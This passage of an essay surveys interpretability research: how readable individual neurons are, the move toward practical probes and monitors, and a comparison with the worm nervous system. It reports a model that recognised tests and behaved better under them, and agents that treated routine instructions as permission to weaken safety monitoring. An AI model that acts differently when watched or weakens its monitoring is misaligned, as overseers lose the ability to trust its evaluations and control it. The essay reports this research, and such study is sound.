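Cammarata blames the earlier results on poor tools and on the design of the networks. The people who first studied InceptionV1, the image-recognition network, could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of those neurons are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, the neurons in smaller versions should have combined unrelated concepts. Instead they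 covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

Cammarata also withdraws a well-known piece of evidence from 2020. He and Olah had found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as a way of storing the car signal for later neurons to use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

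Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs may have started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the neuron easier to understand, but it also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such choices and treats it as a rough guide.

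Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They used the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They then tested their guesses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

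Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. Silencing neurons one at a time would have been misleading here, as with the worm neurons that control the dauer stage.

The most direct test of whether people understand a neuron is to predict its activity from a description in words. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write the descriptions and gave them to a language model:

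| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Imitate the neuron's strong activity, word piece by word piece | Undoes 73% of the damage from silencing it, relative to the best possible |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger than anything in 10 billion word pieces of ordinary text |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because random text is rarely related to a given neuron's topic. The other two are harder to achieve without a good description, and together they are strong evidence that the descriptions capture much of what neurons do when they are highly active.

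Some evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image-recognition network AlexNet, combinations of neurons gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than single neurons. But AlexNet dates from 2012, so it lacks the design improvements that Cammarata credits. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to models whose designs are secret.

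inneratom-ai raises two more problems. The model Tigges studied sends each word piece to a few groups of neurons called experts. In two other models of this kind, much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the sorting of words into groups, since a simple clustering method produced nearly the same effect. Nobody has yet run this check on Tigges's own model. The other problem is the number of neurons involved. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each word piece to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

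So neurons are probably much easier to interpret than researchers believed in 2023, but this does not yet make a model's behavior easy to explain. Perfect 15-word descriptions of those 286,000 neurons would total more than four million words for a single word piece. Someone would still have to find the few neurons that mattered and work out how they combined.

### From full understanding to practical tests

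Nanda, who led the work on the adding network, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has become much less ambitious about the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", simple formulas fitted to activations. He wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

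In December 2025, his team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". Trained features like those in circuit tracing reproduce a model only approximately, and the remaining error showed no signs of going away. When a researcher silences one part of a model, other parts compensate, so experiments don't give clean results. And because models increasingly work as agents, a full explanation would also have to cover random sampling, long conversations and tool use.

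The team spent much of 2024 on such features. It had measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, but came to think that this was a poor measure of their usefulness. Results on practical tasks were mixed. For example, the team had expected detectors built from features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs, but they generally did not. Features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

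The team now chooses a task with a measurable result and starts with the simplest method that might work. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behavior. The rate of bad behavior had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of bad behavior rose to about 8%.

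This is a good example of control without much explanation. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, yet they found a problem that was not visible in its behavior. The DeepMind team acknowledges that this approach is risky, because an intervention can have side effects and it is hard to be sure that the model was reacting to the test. The team does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time, but considers it one bet among several and wants to judge it by practical results too.

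Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prefers work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the newest models solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading their output. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It also wants to find the causes of bad behavior that has already happened.

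The change in priorities is only weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, since Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. The shift took place over the past year, so most of it came before October, when Cammarata wrote in an essay that the outlook for interpretability was far better than he had feared. The two positions are compatible, because readable neurons can be useful long before anyone understands the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a detector trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped them show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

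Full access to a network does not guarantee even a partial explanation of its behavior. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### The same pattern as in the worm

By 2013 biologists had explained how the worm escapes from touch and linked most of its neuron classes to some behavior, but they could not explain how its nervous system works as a whole. Researchers understand artificial networks in much the same partial way. They can trace how a model, given a city, names the capital of that city's state, and they can say what most neurons in some models respond to, but they can't explain most of what a model does.

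The circuits that researchers have explained in the worm and in language models are mostly short. For example, a touch neuron in the worm excites an interneuron, which drives a motor neuron. In a language model, the name of a city activates a representation of the state it is in, which helps select an answer. Researchers tended to choose circuits that looked manageable, so the share of explained circuits among published studies probably overstates how much of either system people could explain today. The worm's nerve ring and a model's work on a long task both involve many more interactions, and understanding each part separately has not been enough to explain them.

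The shortfall has different causes in the worm and in language models. Better measurements could still fill gaps in the worm's map, but researchers who study a language model they can download already have every number in it. They lack a compact account of those numbers.

But progress has been faster than in research on the worm. Attribution graphs of a working language model came about two years after the published account of the adding network. Researchers also overturned much of their own view of neurons within two years. Biologists needed far longer to revise the worm's map and measure how its neurons affect one another. The work on the adding network also sets a clear standard for both fields, because the network still worked after researchers replaced most of its neurons with their explanation of what those neurons did. Nobody has done the same for a whole worm or a large language model.
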